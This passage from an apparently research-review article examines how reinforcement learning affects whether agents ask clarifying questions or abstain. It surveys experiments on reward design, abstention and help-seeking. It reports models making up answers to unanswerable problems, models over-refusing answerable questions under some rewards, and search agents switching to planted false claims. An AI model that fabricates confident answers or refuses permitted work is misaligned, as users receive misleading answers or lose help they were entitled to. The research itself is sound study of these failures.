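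For software repair, the researchers also changed the reward to distinguish wrong patches from episodes that produce no patch to test. A wrong patch still earns 0, but an episode that ends with nothing to test, because of a crash, a timeout or a missing patch, earns −0.2. An agent that stops to ask, gets no answer and never submits would also earn −0.2, so asking becomes worse than guessing wrong. Like the length penalty discussed earlier, this discourages asking even when every guess fails. If 15 attempts in a group of 16 submit wrong patches and one submits nothing, that one has an advantage of about −3.9.

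The recipe also includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model, with a strength of 0.0001 on AppWorld and 0.01 on repair. Even this small penalty helped on AppWorld. Without it, the variety in the model's choices collapsed late in training and its development-set score stalled at 81.6, compared with 87.3 when the penalty was used. But the penalty would do little to preserve a habit that consistently loses reward. By the formula given earlier, a strength of 0.01 would eventually take a model that asks on 20 per cent of attempts down to about 0.2 per cent, even if each question only drew a canned reply. A short run might stop well before that point.

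### What earlier training stages contribute

Reinforcement learning usually starts from a model that has already been trained to imitate thousands of agent episodes, and those often come from environments where no user responds as well. *Data Recipes for Agentic Models* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) compared 95 ways of producing tasks for such episodes. For each one, a stronger "teacher" model, usually GLM-4.7, attempted the tasks alone in a sandbox, and the researchers fine-tuned a small model on 10,000 of the resulting episodes. Changing only the task source shifted the small model's scores on a sample of SWE-bench Verified by up to 30 percentage points.

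They ranked every choice by its average result on three benchmarks of autonomous work, so data would not have ranked higher for teaching a model to ask good questions. One of their more effective filters removed episodes with fewer than five turns, which would have included any episode that the teacher ended that early to ask something.

Raoof and colleagues also tried having a model clarify or harden the task descriptions, but none of these changes beat leaving them alone. This result is not clear evidence against Microsoft AI's rewriting, because vague instructions do harm when hidden tests decide the reward. In supervised fine-tuning, the model copies what the teacher did and loses no reward if a vague instruction leads the teacher to a different solution from the one the tests expect.

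Microsoft AI also follows agentic reinforcement learning with supervised training. The company trained three specialist models, for scientific reasoning, for agentic work, and for helpfulness and safety, and then taught a single model to imitate all three. It kept only the agentic specialist's correct attempts, which excludes any that stopped to ask before fixing the bug. Agentic episodes made up 11 per cent of the examples in the mixture. The helpfulness and safety specialist, trained partly on human preferences, supplied 33 per cent of the examples but only 2 per cent of the text, because its examples were short. The final model could keep a habit of asking clarifying questions through these examples, so its rate of asking would reflect the mixture as well as the agentic environments.

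The training history of most other models is harder to reconstruct. Cursor built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, an open model from Moonshot AI, so the model started with whatever habits Moonshot's training had left. The AppWorld agent began as a Qwen model, and the small models in the data comparison learned from GLM. A disclosed training recipe covers only what the last developer did. Even long technical reports for open models can give little detail about the training data. Raoof and colleagues note that DeepSeek-V4's report has more than 50 pages on design and training but two paragraphs on the data.

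### Phone agents that can ask

An agent that operates a real phone or computer can spend money and delete things, so its developers have more reason to provide a formal way to consult the user. OSWorld, the desktop benchmark described earlier, doesn't provide one. It counts `fail()` as the correct response to its impossible tasks, so an agent trained on them would learn when to give up but not when to ask.

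vivo AI Lab's *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese phone maker vivo, describes an agent with 14 actions. Most are taps, swipes and the like, but two involve the user. With `clarify`, the agent asks a question or requests a confirmation, optionally with a list of choices, and resumes when the user replies. With `call_user`, it stops at a critical screen and hands over control with an explanation. The first is for instructions with more than one reading, and the second for steps that the agent may not take on the user's behalf, such as a payment.

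Training had three stages. The model first learned the format of all 14 actions from several million examples. Supervised fine-tuning on verified episodes then taught it when to use the two actions that involve the user and when to carry on alone. Some episodes in the training data came from a collection method in which the agent asks the user and waits for confirmation when it encounters an irreversible switch or a system warning. About 5,000 more examples covered obstacles such as expired logins and payment checks, some of which call for a person to take over.

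The last stage of vivo's training was reinforcement learning on hundreds of real phones with live accounts. vivo describes the phone executing an action and returning the next screen, but doesn't mention anyone answering the agent's `clarify` actions. The agent may have received a scripted reply, an unchanged screen or nothing.

The reward isn't a plain outcome reward, however. A language model judges the whole episode. If the task has $N_{\text{nec}}$ necessary sub-goals and the agent reaches $N_{\text{done}}$ of them in *T* steps, the reward is

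$$R = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{N_{\text{done}}}{N_{\text{nec}}} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{N_{\text{nec}}}{T}$$

An agent that reaches all four sub-goals in eight steps earns 0.75. If it also asks one unnecessary question, the episode takes nine steps and earns 0.72, which is a mild penalty. (Read literally, the second term exceeds 1 when an agent stops almost immediately, so the real implementation presumably limits it.)

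The judge also rates each step as necessary (+1), harmless but useless (0) or harmful (−1). Training standardises these ratings within the episode and, at the default weight, adds them directly to the episode's overall advantage. If the judge rates eight steps as necessary and the question as useless, the question's step-level advantage is about −2.8, while each of the other steps gets +0.35. If the judge rates the question as necessary too, the question isn't penalised. Whether this stage encourages or suppresses asking therefore depends mostly on the judge, and vivo AI Lab doesn't explain how the judge treats a question that nobody answered. A penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model is meant to protect the boundaries learned earlier.

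The tasks give the agent some reason to ask for help. vivo deliberately writes some instructions in a vague, colloquial style, such as "Get me that one that works without internet", which refers to a translation app's offline dictionary. The agent can work out most of these from context. When a failure analysis finds that an instruction was ambiguous or contradictory, vivo treats the task as defective and sends it back for revision, much as Microsoft AI does with coding tasks. vivo also removes tasks that the current model always fails.

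The results suggest that BlueLM-GUI still consults the user after training. In MobileGUI-VBench, vivo's set of 150 tasks, nearly 40 per cent require the agent to stop and consult the user. An agent that proceeds past a decision about money or private data without using `call_user` fails the task, even if it appears to complete it. BlueLM-GUI passed 87.4 per cent of the tasks, so even if it passed all of the roughly 90 that don't require consultation, it must also have passed about two thirds of the 60 or so that do.

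Other strong agents did much worse on vivo's benchmark. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max scored only 64.2, although it slightly beat BlueLM-GUI on AndroidWorld, a benchmark of ordinary phone tasks, by 85.3 to 84.9. vivo AI Lab concludes that skill at carrying out tasks does not give an agent the judgment to stop and ask. That fits the view that ordinary agent training neglects asking. However, vivo wrote both the benchmark and the training data, so its own model had trained on the rules about when to hand over control, and other models may have lost points because they had not.

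vivo did not count how often the agent used `clarify` or `call_user` before and after reinforcement learning. On an easier benchmark that also contains some tasks requiring consultation, the success rate rose from 74.9 to 82.0 per cent over that stage. A rise of that size could come entirely from better navigation, with the rate of asking moving in either direction underneath it. The success rate doesn't reveal how often the agent interrupted users needlessly, either.

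## How reinforcement learning changes abstention on single questions

Several research groups have tested models on single questions before and after reinforcement learning, a comparison that is missing for vivo's agent, although they measure abstention rather than requests for help. They give a model a question that has no answer, or none that it can find, and record whether it makes one up or replies "I don't know". The models receive the same kind of outcome reward as coding agents, and the results are much easier to score.

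### Maths problems with a missing premise

Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) ran the most direct test in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. They had OpenAI's o3-mini edit about 40,000 competition problems so that they no longer had a definite answer. The model could delete a necessary fact, make one vague, add an impossible condition, refer to something the problem never mentions, or remove the question itself. It could also decline if no plausible edit existed.

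In one problem, someone writes consecutive positive integers on a blackboard, starting with 1, and erases one of them. The average of the rest is 35 7/17, so the erased number is 7. The edited version doesn't say that the list starts with 1, so it has more than one possible answer. For example, the erased number could be 37 if the list runs from 27 to 44, or 21 if it runs from 18 to 52. After ordinary reinforcement learning, a model assumed the list had 18 numbers and answered 37.

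Two of the researchers checked a sample of 300 edits and judged about 87 per cent of o3-mini's edits correct. So perhaps one in eight of the "unanswerable" problems still had an answer or was flawed in some other way.

They trained four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters using PPO, an older algorithm that estimates its baseline with a second network. A correct answer received a reward of 1 and anything else received 0. Every prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it did not know the answer. In the ordinary training run, however, every problem had an answer, so abstaining always received 0.

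On all three sets of unanswerable questions tested, all four models abstained less after this training. On one set, made up of word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30 per cent before training and 8 per cent after, while the other three models refused 1 per cent or less after. None of the models had been good at abstaining before, so the drop is larger in proportion than in percentage points.

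This is good evidence for the learning claim, at least for abstention, because the researchers compared the same models on the same questions before and after training. There is also some evidence of carry-over, because "I don't know" was never the right reply during training and the models kept avoiding it on problems where it was right.

Song and colleagues then replaced 10 per cent of the training problems with unanswerable ones, on which only "I don't know" earned the reward. The refusal rate on the unanswerable word problems rose to between 79 and 85 per cent for the three larger models. These models must have been distinguishing the two kinds of problem, because abstaining more often on both kinds would have gained a point on a tenth of the problems and lost about half a point, on average, on the rest.

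The improvement also appeared on factual questions that nobody can answer, such as where all aliens live. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on these rose from 9 to 99 per cent. This result is harder to interpret because all the answerable test questions were maths, so a model that had started refusing factual questions in general would have scored just as well.

The 10 per cent mixture usually reduced accuracy on answerable problems by no more than five points, though the loss reached ten points on a set of 40 competition problems. The 50 per cent mixture reduced accuracy more for most models. Average accuracy fell from about 55 to 45 per cent for the base version of Qwen2.5-7B and from 36 to 25 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct stayed between 50 and 53 per cent.

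After training on the 10 per cent mixture, the 1.5-billion-parameter maths model refused just 4 per cent of the word problems, up from zero. It began abstaining reliably only when 30 per cent of its training problems were unanswerable.

### Reasoning models and the models they came from

A month later, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) at Meta published a larger comparison, *AbstentionBench*. It combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer outright. One question gives a dog's prescription as 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and asks how much to give her, without mentioning her weight. The paper's definition of abstention includes expressing uncertainty and asking for clarification, so it partly overlaps with help-seeking. A language model judged the responses and agreed with human labels 88 per cent of the time.

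Their best-known result is that two reasoning models abstained 24 per cent less, on average, than the ordinary models they came from. One was a Llama model fine-tuned on the output of DeepSeek-R1, and the other was s1.1, made from a Qwen model. This is weaker evidence about reinforcement learning than it looks, because both models were made by supervised fine-tuning on reasoning that other models had written. Imitation may well pass on the habits of a model trained with reinforcement learning, but the comparison can't separate those habits from other effects of the fine-tuning.

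Tülu 3 gives a better test because its developers released a version of the model after each stage of training. Kirichenko and colleagues found that abstention improved on most kinds of question during supervised fine-tuning and training on human preferences. It then got worse after reinforcement learning on maths and on instructions that a program can check. The pattern was similar in the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter models.

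Questions whose context lacks a key detail are the closest match to an underspecified task. For these questions, the sharp drop came earlier, during supervised fine-tuning. The researchers suspect that the fine-tuning data contained few such questions. An agent's tendency not to point out missing information could therefore predate its reinforcement learning.

Reasoning length can also affect abstention. When the researchers let s1.1 reason for longer, from 512 tokens up to 4,096, its accuracy rose but its abstention stayed flat or fell, depending on the dataset. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

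Some of the ability to abstain seems to survive reinforcement learning. The reasoning models often expressed doubt while working but still gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models have some internal grasp of whether a problem is solvable but don't act on it. In *AbstentionBench*, a system prompt that described when not to answer raised abstention in both reasoning and ordinary models, without making them much more likely to abstain on questions they should have answered. A low abstention rate therefore doesn't prove that a model can't recognise an unanswerable question.

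### Search agents that stop saying "I don't know"

A search agent still answers one question, but it can look things up several times first. In *EchoSpec*, Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) tested such agents on questions that depend on a particular Wikipedia passage. They deleted that passage from the agent's copy of Wikipedia, then removed other passages until the search tool no longer returned the answer. The agent should then abstain.

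Before reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 47 per cent of these questions. The researchers trained it with the recipe of Search-R1, a search agent whose reward is 1 for an exact match with the reference answer and 0 otherwise. Within 100 training steps, abstention fell to between 3 and 14 per cent in three runs.

The 47 per cent figure makes the untrained model's judgment look better than it was. Every model tested abstained only 5 to 10 percentage points more often when the evidence was missing than when it was present, so much of the lost abstention was refusal to answer questions that had answers. Training removed indiscriminate caution, which is a smaller loss than good judgment about when to abstain would have been.

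The prompt also had a large effect. The released Search-R1 agent, which other researchers had trained, abstained on 0.2 per cent of the deleted-evidence questions with its own prompt and on 36.6 per cent when the prompt offered abstention as an option. The agents that Yang and colleagues trained with the exact-match reward abstained on less than 3 per cent even when the prompt offered that option. One possible explanation is that the released agent seldom abstained during training because its prompt didn't suggest it, so there were few abstentions for the reward to discourage. If asking works the same way, a model trained in a harness with no asking tool might keep more of its tendency to ask than one that had the tool and got no replies. This is speculation from a single comparison.

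Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, cast doubt on the remedy of mixing unanswerable questions into training. They used reinforcement learning to train search agents. When they started directly from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, raising the share of unanswerable questions from 10 to 30 per cent raised refusals on the test questions from 6 to 52 per cent and lowered accuracy from 48 to 31 per cent. When the model had first imitated 5,000 searches by a stronger model, it refused at most 1.8 per cent of the time, whatever the mixture.

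The model that had imitated those searches almost never refused, so the reward had few refusals to reinforce. The 1.5-billion-parameter maths model may have had the same problem. Mixing in unanswerable questions works when the model already abstains sometimes, and the right proportion seems to differ between models.

### When abstaining pays

Let *p* be the model's chance of answering correctly. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one costs *w*, and abstaining earns *a*. Answering is then worth $p - w(1-p)$ on average, so abstaining pays when

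$$p < \frac{a+w}{1+w}$$

Under an ordinary outcome reward, *a* and *w* are both 0, so the threshold is 0. Abstaining then never has a higher expected reward than answering, however unlikely the model is to be right. With *a* = 0.25 and *w* = 1, the threshold is 0.625, so the model should answer only if its chance of being right is at least that high.

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trace this kind of comparison to a rule Chow published in 1970, and they tested whether models trained with GRPO follow it. In one of their seven set-ups, a small model answered grade-school maths problems and could get a guaranteed reward for saying "I don't know". It was right about 70 per cent of the time when it answered, so under the rule it should keep answering as long as the reward for abstaining is less than 0.70 of the reward for a correct answer. The other six set-ups replaced abstention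 with a different safe reply, such as calling a program correct when no test could prove otherwise. In all seven, when the reward for the safe reply was below the threshold, no run ended with the model giving that reply to nearly everything.

Some runs also kept attempting problems even though their success rate started slightly too low to make attempts worthwhile. The success rate rises during training, and if it rises quickly enough, attempts become worthwhile before the model stops making them. A model that stops too early doesn't get the practice it needs to reach that point.

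The threshold holds only if the algorithm preserves the size of the rewards, and standard GRPO doesn't always do so. Suppose a group of eight attempts contains seven wrong answers and one abstention. Yang and colleagues prove that after division by the standard deviation, the abstention gets an advantage of +2.65 and each wrong answer gets −0.38, whether the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.01 or 10, because the penalty cancels out. The size of the length penalty canceled out in much the same way in the earlier example. They used a penalty of 0.1, for which the model should abstain only when its chance of being right is below 9 per cent. With the division, it was abstaining on 61 to 79 per cent of answerable questions within 50 steps. Without the division, changing the penalty again changed how often the model abstained.

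The same distortion probably contributed to a failure in experiments by Zhang and colleagues. They gave a search agent a reward of 0.05 for abstaining and no penalty for wrong answers, so abstaining was the better choice only when the agent had less than a 5 per cent chance of being right. The agent refused 99.9 per cent of questions, whereas the same training without the abstention reward produced an agent that answered about half of them correctly. They attribute the result to refusing being easier than searching. Their version of GRPO also normalises rewards within each group, so when every answer in a group fails, an abstention worth 0.05 would get as large a boost as one worth 1.

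### What better rewards achieved

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) varied the reward for abstaining while keeping +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. They trained two small models, IBM's Granite-3.3-2B and Alibaba's Qwen-3-4B, on four-option questions from medical entrance exams, with "I don't know" as a fifth choice. The values in the threshold column come from the formula above, and the other figures are percentages of the test questions.

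| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Granite: correct / wrong / abstained | Qwen: correct / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 44.8 / 48.6 / 6.6 | 65.4 / 27.3 / 7.3 |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 15 / 6 / 78 | 55.7 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10.3 / 41 |

The formula explains much of this table. At a reward of −0.5 for abstaining, the threshold is 0.25, which is the chance of guessing right among four options. Abstaining therefore never beats a random guess, and neither model abstained. Granite answered a little under half of the questions correctly, and its abstention rate jumped from 7 to 78 per cent as the threshold rose past that success rate, from 0.375 to 0.5. Qwen was right about two thirds of the time, and its abstention rate changed more gradually.

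Granite refused every question when the reward for abstaining was 0.3, but by the formula it should have answered some. At a reward of 0, it answered about a fifth of the questions and got 71 per cent of those right, so its chance of being right on some questions should have been above the 0.65 threshold.

With a reward of 0.3, Qwen's wrong answers fell to 10.3 per cent of the questions. Without the option to abstain, the untrained model got 32.5 per cent wrong and 67.5 per cent right. The fairer comparison is with the untrained model when it could abstain. Measured that way, training cut wrong answers by 17 points and correct answers by about as much. That trade only breaks even if a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct one does good, but it is worth making if wrong answers do more harm, as they may in medicine. The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points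 mean little.

Rewarding abstention directly did not increase it on open-ended maths. Granite abstained on 0.03 per cent of those problems before training and on none afterwards, though its accuracy rose from 46 to 66 per cent. Jha and colleagues attribute this to insufficient exploration. When they first fine-tuned the model on examples in which 30 per cent of the answers had been replaced at random with "I don't know", it abstained on 39 per cent of problems after reinforcement learning, but only 35 per cent of its answers were correct.

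A fixed reward for abstaining is the same for easy and hard questions. Zhang and colleagues instead estimated *p* for each training question by running an ordinarily trained version of the agent, and set the reward for abstaining to $1 - p^{\gamma}$. At their preferred setting, γ = 0.2, abstaining has a higher expected reward than answering on questions that the agent gets right less than about a quarter of the time. A further adjustment keeps the overall refusal rate near its expected level. For the agent that had first imitated a stronger model, accuracy fell only from 55.2 to 52.9 per cent, while the share of its attempted answers that were correct rose from 55.9 to 66.2 per cent. A fixed reward of 0.2 raised that share to a similar 64.9 per cent but cut accuracy to 48.8 per cent.

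### Saying what is missing

An agent with a responsive user would need to say what information it lacks, and "I don't know" doesn't do that. In *Abstain-R1*, Zhai, Liang and Kang (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to identify the missing information. About 30 per cent of its reinforcement learning problems were unanswerable. On these, the model received a reward of 0.3 for saying "I don't know", and a further 0.7 if a second model judged that its explanation identified what was missing. On answerable problems, it received 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong answer and −1 for abstaining.

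The trained model refused 68.1 per cent of unanswerable test questions, up from 9.4 per cent before training. It correctly explained what was missing for 55.1 per cent of the unanswerable questions, up from 0.6 per cent. Some of this improvement came from supervised fine-tuning on written examples before the reinforcement learning. Accuracy on answerable questions also rose, from 48.8 to 57.2 per cent.

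A version trained without unanswerable questions reached 67.5 per cent accuracy, about ten points higher, but refused only 4.4 per cent of unanswerable questions. Without a penalty for refusing answerable questions, the model refused 82.4 per cent of unanswerable questions but also 36.2 per cent of answerable questions, compared with 20.4 per cent of answerable questions when the penalty was −1.

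This reward teaches the model to spot defective questions but not to admit when a question is too hard for it. If the question has an answer, abstaining earns −1 and a wrong guess earns 0, so guessing is better even when the model has almost no chance of being right. Zhai and colleagues also left out ambiguous questions, the kind a user could most easily clarify.

An and Xu (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, tried to teach a model when it is likely to be wrong, without labelling any question as unanswerable. The model answers each question ten times and adds "sure" or "unsure" to each answer. It earns a reward for "sure" if at least five of the ten answers agree with that one, and for "unsure" if fewer do. A separate reward for correct answers discourages the model from repeating the same mistake. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy hardly changed on trivia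 questions outside the training set, going from 51.7 to 51.3 per cent, but it fell from 27.6 to 20.4 per cent on a set of real search queries.

Agreement among a model's attempts would be an unreliable sign of whether it needs to ask. If a model building the daily sales report always assumes UTC, all ten attempts agree, and it learns to be confident about a time zone that nobody specified.

### What a single question leaves out

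The threshold compares the reward for answering with a fixed reward for abstaining. When a user can reply, the agent can also ask, and the inequality for asking covers that option. A model that has learned exactly when to abstain could still be wrong to do so if one short question would have let it finish the task. The model in *Abstain-R1* names the missing fact and stops, and nobody supplies it. Experiments in which someone supplies the missing premise on request are closer to a test of asking.

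A single question also gives the model nothing to explore. For a coding agent, *p* changes as it reads files and runs tests, so "I don't know" may be the wrong answer on the first turn if the logs contain the fact. Yang and colleagues tested search agents by planting eight paraphrased copies of a false claim among the documents while leaving the true source in place. On questions the agents had previously answered correctly, they switched to the false claim 25 to 34 per cent of the time if they had found the true source, and 70 to 85 per cent if they hadn't. Much of the failure came from stopping the search too early. An agent that guesses a time zone may likewise have stopped looking too soon, and training it to abstain more readily would not make it search more.

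A wrong answer in these experiments carries the same penalty *w* every time and harms nobody. In a real task, the harm from a mistake depends on the step. If abstaining earns 0 and *w* is 0.05 for renaming a temporary file, the agent should go ahead when its chance of being right is above about 5 per cent. If *w* is 19 for deleting customer records, that chance should be at least 95 per cent. Training with one value of *w* does not reward a model for adjusting its threshold to the step. These experiments also don't test whether an agent seeks confirmation before a step like deleting records.

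## How often trained agents ask when someone could answer

The experiments on single questions compared the same model before and after training. Nobody appears to have published the equivalent for help-seeking, which would count the questions a model asks a responsive user before and after training in an environment where no user responds. The evidence that such training makes agents ask less is therefore indirect, and most of it comes from finished models whose training outsiders can only partly reconstruct.

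### The comparison that is missing

A clean version of the experiment would include a second training run from the same starting model, identical except that a simulated user answers questions. Without it, a fall in asking could mean that the agent had become better at finding things out for itself. The testing wouldn't need many tasks. If the model asked on 20 per cent of 200 underspecified tasks before training and on 10 per cent after, the drop would be about 2.8 times its standard error. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) did one of the two runs, reinforcement learning with a simulated human, but their aim was to make research agents better collaborators.

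Many developers already have a training run with no responsive user, and some have examined it closely. *LEGO-RL* (2026) compares 420 episodes from the start of one coding run with 420 from the end. By the end, the agent reread a file it had edited in 98 per cent of episodes, up from 74 per cent, and it looked at 6.9 files before its first edit, up from 3.5. *CodeMidas* (2026) tracks similar habits, such as how many checks an agent runs after its last edit. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) pairs runs by the same model before and after training, and the median episode on one benchmark shrank from 150 steps to 98. Raoof and colleagues also compared a model before and after training, and found that the trained model made more tool calls and that its failed calls rose from 5.9 to 8.8 per episode.

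None of these tallies includes questions to a user. In a harness with no asking tool, the count would probably be close to zero both before and after training. The extra reading before the first edit would also complicate a later count, because part of any drop in questions would be an improvement.

A loose analogy comes from models that can call a tool while answering questions about images and charts. *PRIOR* (2026) compares two versions of the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-VL. Their supervised fine-tuning differed, but when reinforcement learning began they used the tool at almost the same rate, on 59.8 and 58.5 per cent of questions. Both then went through 64 GRPO updates with the same reward. The first version used the tool on 12 per cent of questions after eight updates and on 0.12 per cent after 64. The second dropped to 2.9 per cent after 16 updates, then rose to 19.1 per cent,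 and finished about three points more accurate than the first.

So a few dozen updates can nearly eliminate an optional action, and two models that start out similar can end up behaving very differently. One important difference from silent training is that the tool worked, whereas nobody answers questions in a silent environment. The first model therefore stopped using a real source of information. It also used the tool often at the start, and the rate of asking can't fall nearly as far in a model that seldom asks to begin with.

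### Being able to ask and choosing to

An agent's ability to ask for help is how well it asks questions and uses the replies when something makes it ask. Its propensity is how often it asks without being told to, when it can ask and someone would answer. The learning claim is about propensity. An agent could ask less often without getting worse at asking, much as the reasoning models in the abstention tests expressed doubt while working and then gave a definite answer.

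*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) measures how well a model asks questions separately from how it decides when to stop asking. The researchers trained models with either patient or impatient simulated users, then tested them under two rules. Fixed asking gave the model a set budget of questions, while open asking let it ask up to twice as many and decide when to stop. With fixed asking and a patient user, the model trained with patient users gained 50.6 points on the researchers' measure of recovered utility, and the one trained with impatient users gained 48.7. Both had learned to ask much better questions, and they improved by about the same amount.

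Under open asking, both models asked too little. With a patient user, the patient-trained model got 1.9 fewer answers on average than under the fixed rule, and the impatient-trained model got 4.8 fewer. This comparison comes closest to testing the carry-over claim, because the models had trained with different users and the impatient-trained model asked even less, although the user would have kept answering. But neither model trained with a silent user. Both got answers in training and still asked too little, so a low rate of asking does not by itself show that a model trained in a silent environment.

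### Incomplete bug reports

In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) started with the 500 bug reports in SWE-bench Verified, which human reviewers had judged complete. They had GPT-4o shorten each one, mostly by removing code snippets and error messages. Agents then worked on the bugs in three settings. In the full setting, the agent got the original report. In the hidden setting, it got the short version and had nobody to ask. In the interaction setting, it got the short version and could question a simulated user who had the original report and knew which files needed changing. If asked about anything else, the simulated user replied that it didn't have the information.

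All six models fixed significantly more bugs with interaction than without, with relative gains of up to 74 per cent. With interaction, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89 per cent of its performance in the full setting, while Llama 3.1 70B reached 54 per cent. Some of these ratios are based on small numbers. From Vijayvargiya and colleagues' breakdown, Llama fixed only about 5 per cent of the bugs with interaction, while Claude Sonnet 4 fixed about 62 per cent.

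The prompt in the interaction setting required the models to ask, so these gains measure what they can do when they ask. The requirement was necessary because, without it, the models went ahead on most issues without asking anything, even when the short report left out a lot. Encouraging them to ask did not make them selective about when to ask either. Only Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 could tell incomplete reports from complete ones with much accuracy, at 89 and 84 per cent.

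Two of the models that had to be told to ask, Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-V2, came out in 2024. As with CodeLlama's guessing, something other than long agentic training must explain why they didn't ask without being told, and the same cause may explain some of later models' failure to ask.

Qwen 3 Coder, from 2025, fits the learning claim better. It fixed about as many fully described bugs as Claude Sonnet 4 but needed stronger prompting before it would interact. When the user told it which file to change, it searched the code for the file anyway. It fixed 52 per cent of the bugs for which it was given a location and 55 per cent of the others. Vijayvargiya and colleagues suspect that it follows a set routine on SWE-bench-style problems. Heavy training on such problems could produce that routine, but this is one model, and nobody outside Alibaba can compare it with a version trained without them.

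Not asking also worked better on this benchmark than it would in ordinary work. Qwen 3 Coder filled some gaps using prior knowledge of these public projects, and its correct guesses may have inflated its score in the hidden setting. Claude Sonnet 4 compensated for missing detail by exploring the code and trying several fixes. Both behaviors raise *q*, the chance of success without asking, and so reduce the benefit of asking.

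### The same model with different instructions

In *Dialogue-SWEBench*, King and Flanigan (2026) varied how much they encouraged agents to ask questions. They rewrote each of the same 500 bug reports as a short opening request without the key details. Every agent could use a tool, `message_user`, to message a simulated user and get a reply. The simulated user had the full report but no access to the code, and a second pass checked each reply for invented facts before the agent saw it.

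Each of four models worked in three harnesses with the same tools. The first was the unmodified version of OpenHands, a standard coding-agent harness. The second was the interactive version of OpenHands from Vijayvargiya and colleagues. The third was designed by King and Flanigan, and its prompt tells the agent to list the details it needs, mark the unknown ones and keep asking until it has enough to start. The table gives the percentage of bugs fixed.

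| Model | Standard OpenHands | Interactive OpenHands | List the gaps, then ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 34.3 | 54.2 | 58.8 |
| GPT-5 | 47.5 | 54.6 | 58.0 |
| Devstral 2 Small | 26.8 | 42.2 | 38.6 |
| Qwen3 Coder (30B) | 23.2 | 25.4 | 32.3 |

Agents in the standard harness rarely asked the user for information, although they had a tool for doing so. The researchers measured this by having a model classify every message as seeking information or not, and its labels agreed closely with human ones. Each model fixed the most bugs in the harness where it sought information most often.

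New instructions raised GPT-5 mini's score by 20 to 25 points without changing its weights. If training had made it less likely to ask, it still had the skill and could use it when prompted. Asking also cut its average episode from 49 steps to 41 in the interactive version, and its cost per problem from 26 cents to 23, so an agent that weighed its options well would have asked without being told. The saving isn't general, because Claude Sonnet 4's episodes in *Ambig-SWE* grew longer, from 65 steps to 75.

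The gains vary a good deal between models. King and Flanigan describe both Devstral 2 Small and Qwen3 Coder as trained for agentic coding, yet the interactive harness added 15 points for Devstral and 2 for Qwen3 Coder. Being trained for agentic coding evidently doesn't determine how a model responds to an invitation to ask. More encouragement doesn't always help, since some of GPT-5's failures on the easier bugs came from asking too many needless questions.

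Other work on harnesses supports this. Edwards and Schuster's pair of agents also outperformed a single agent, presumably in part because one agent's only job was to look for gaps. *CONTRA* (2026) describes another method that needs no training. The method looks for implementation choices that would change how the program behaves, tests them by running code, and asks the user only about those that still need an answer. It improved the choice of questions in all four coding agents tested.

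### When asking is part of the assignment

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most recent evidence on ability. Its 100 tasks come from real jobs on Upwork, a freelance marketplace, that each paid at least $4,000. The agent receives the client's incomplete request and questions a simulated client until the agent is ready, then has to write the software with no further help. A separate copy of the agent, starting from the same conversation, answers questions about what the client wants.

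GPT-6 Astra did best of nine current models, passing all the acceptance tests on 67 of the tasks and scoring 87.5 per cent on the questions about the client's requirements. The weakest model passed all the tests on 39 tasks. These models have presumably had far more agentic training than those in *Ambig-SWE*, yet they can still interview a client competently. GPT-6 Astra may have had an advantage, because the researchers used it to extract the requirements from the original conversations between clients and freelancers.

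SWE-Clar instructs the agent to clarify the critical details before it starts, so the scores provide little evidence of how likely an agent is to ask without being told to. The two scores had a correlation of 0.89 across the nine models. This may be because understanding the client leads to better software, but a generally stronger model would also do better on both.

*ClarEval* tests the same ability on a smaller scale. Each of its 2,250 programming problems omits a goal or a premise, or replaces a precise term with a vague one. In a single opening reply, GPT-5-Coder's questions covered 86.7 per cent of the points that human annotators considered essential. Qwen2.5-Coder, from an earlier generation, covered 85.5 per cent, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 covered 85.2 per cent. The paper's text gives GPT-5-Coder a lead of 8 to 9 points, but the scores it reports give a lead of less than two.

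The models differed more in how efficiently they asked. In longer conversations with scripted replies, GPT-5-Coder took 1.5 turns on average to settle a missing premise, compared with 2.4 for Qwen2.5-Coder. So on these short problems, newer coding models have not become worse at noticing what is missing. *ClarEval* scores the questions in a conversation about a problem, so it cannot show whether an agent twenty steps into a repair would stop to ask one.

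### A research agent with an unanswered tool

The tendency to ask looks much lower in a small test by Emami, Willard and colleagues (2026), whose paper *Position* argues that researchers should study scientific agents together with the people who use them. They gave GPT-5 mini ten tasks, each going from a research idea to a finished report. The agent had a tool called `ask_user` and a prompt that encouraged it to seek feedback, but it used the tool only once across all ten tasks. When the prompt told it to call the tool before every action, it made 92 calls.

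Every call to the tool returned an automatic message telling the agent to continue. The agent scored 0.39 without the tool, 0.36 when encouraged to ask questions and 0.24 when required to. The earlier arithmetic predicts a fall like this when a harness sends a canned reply. Ten tasks are too few to put much weight on the size of the drop.

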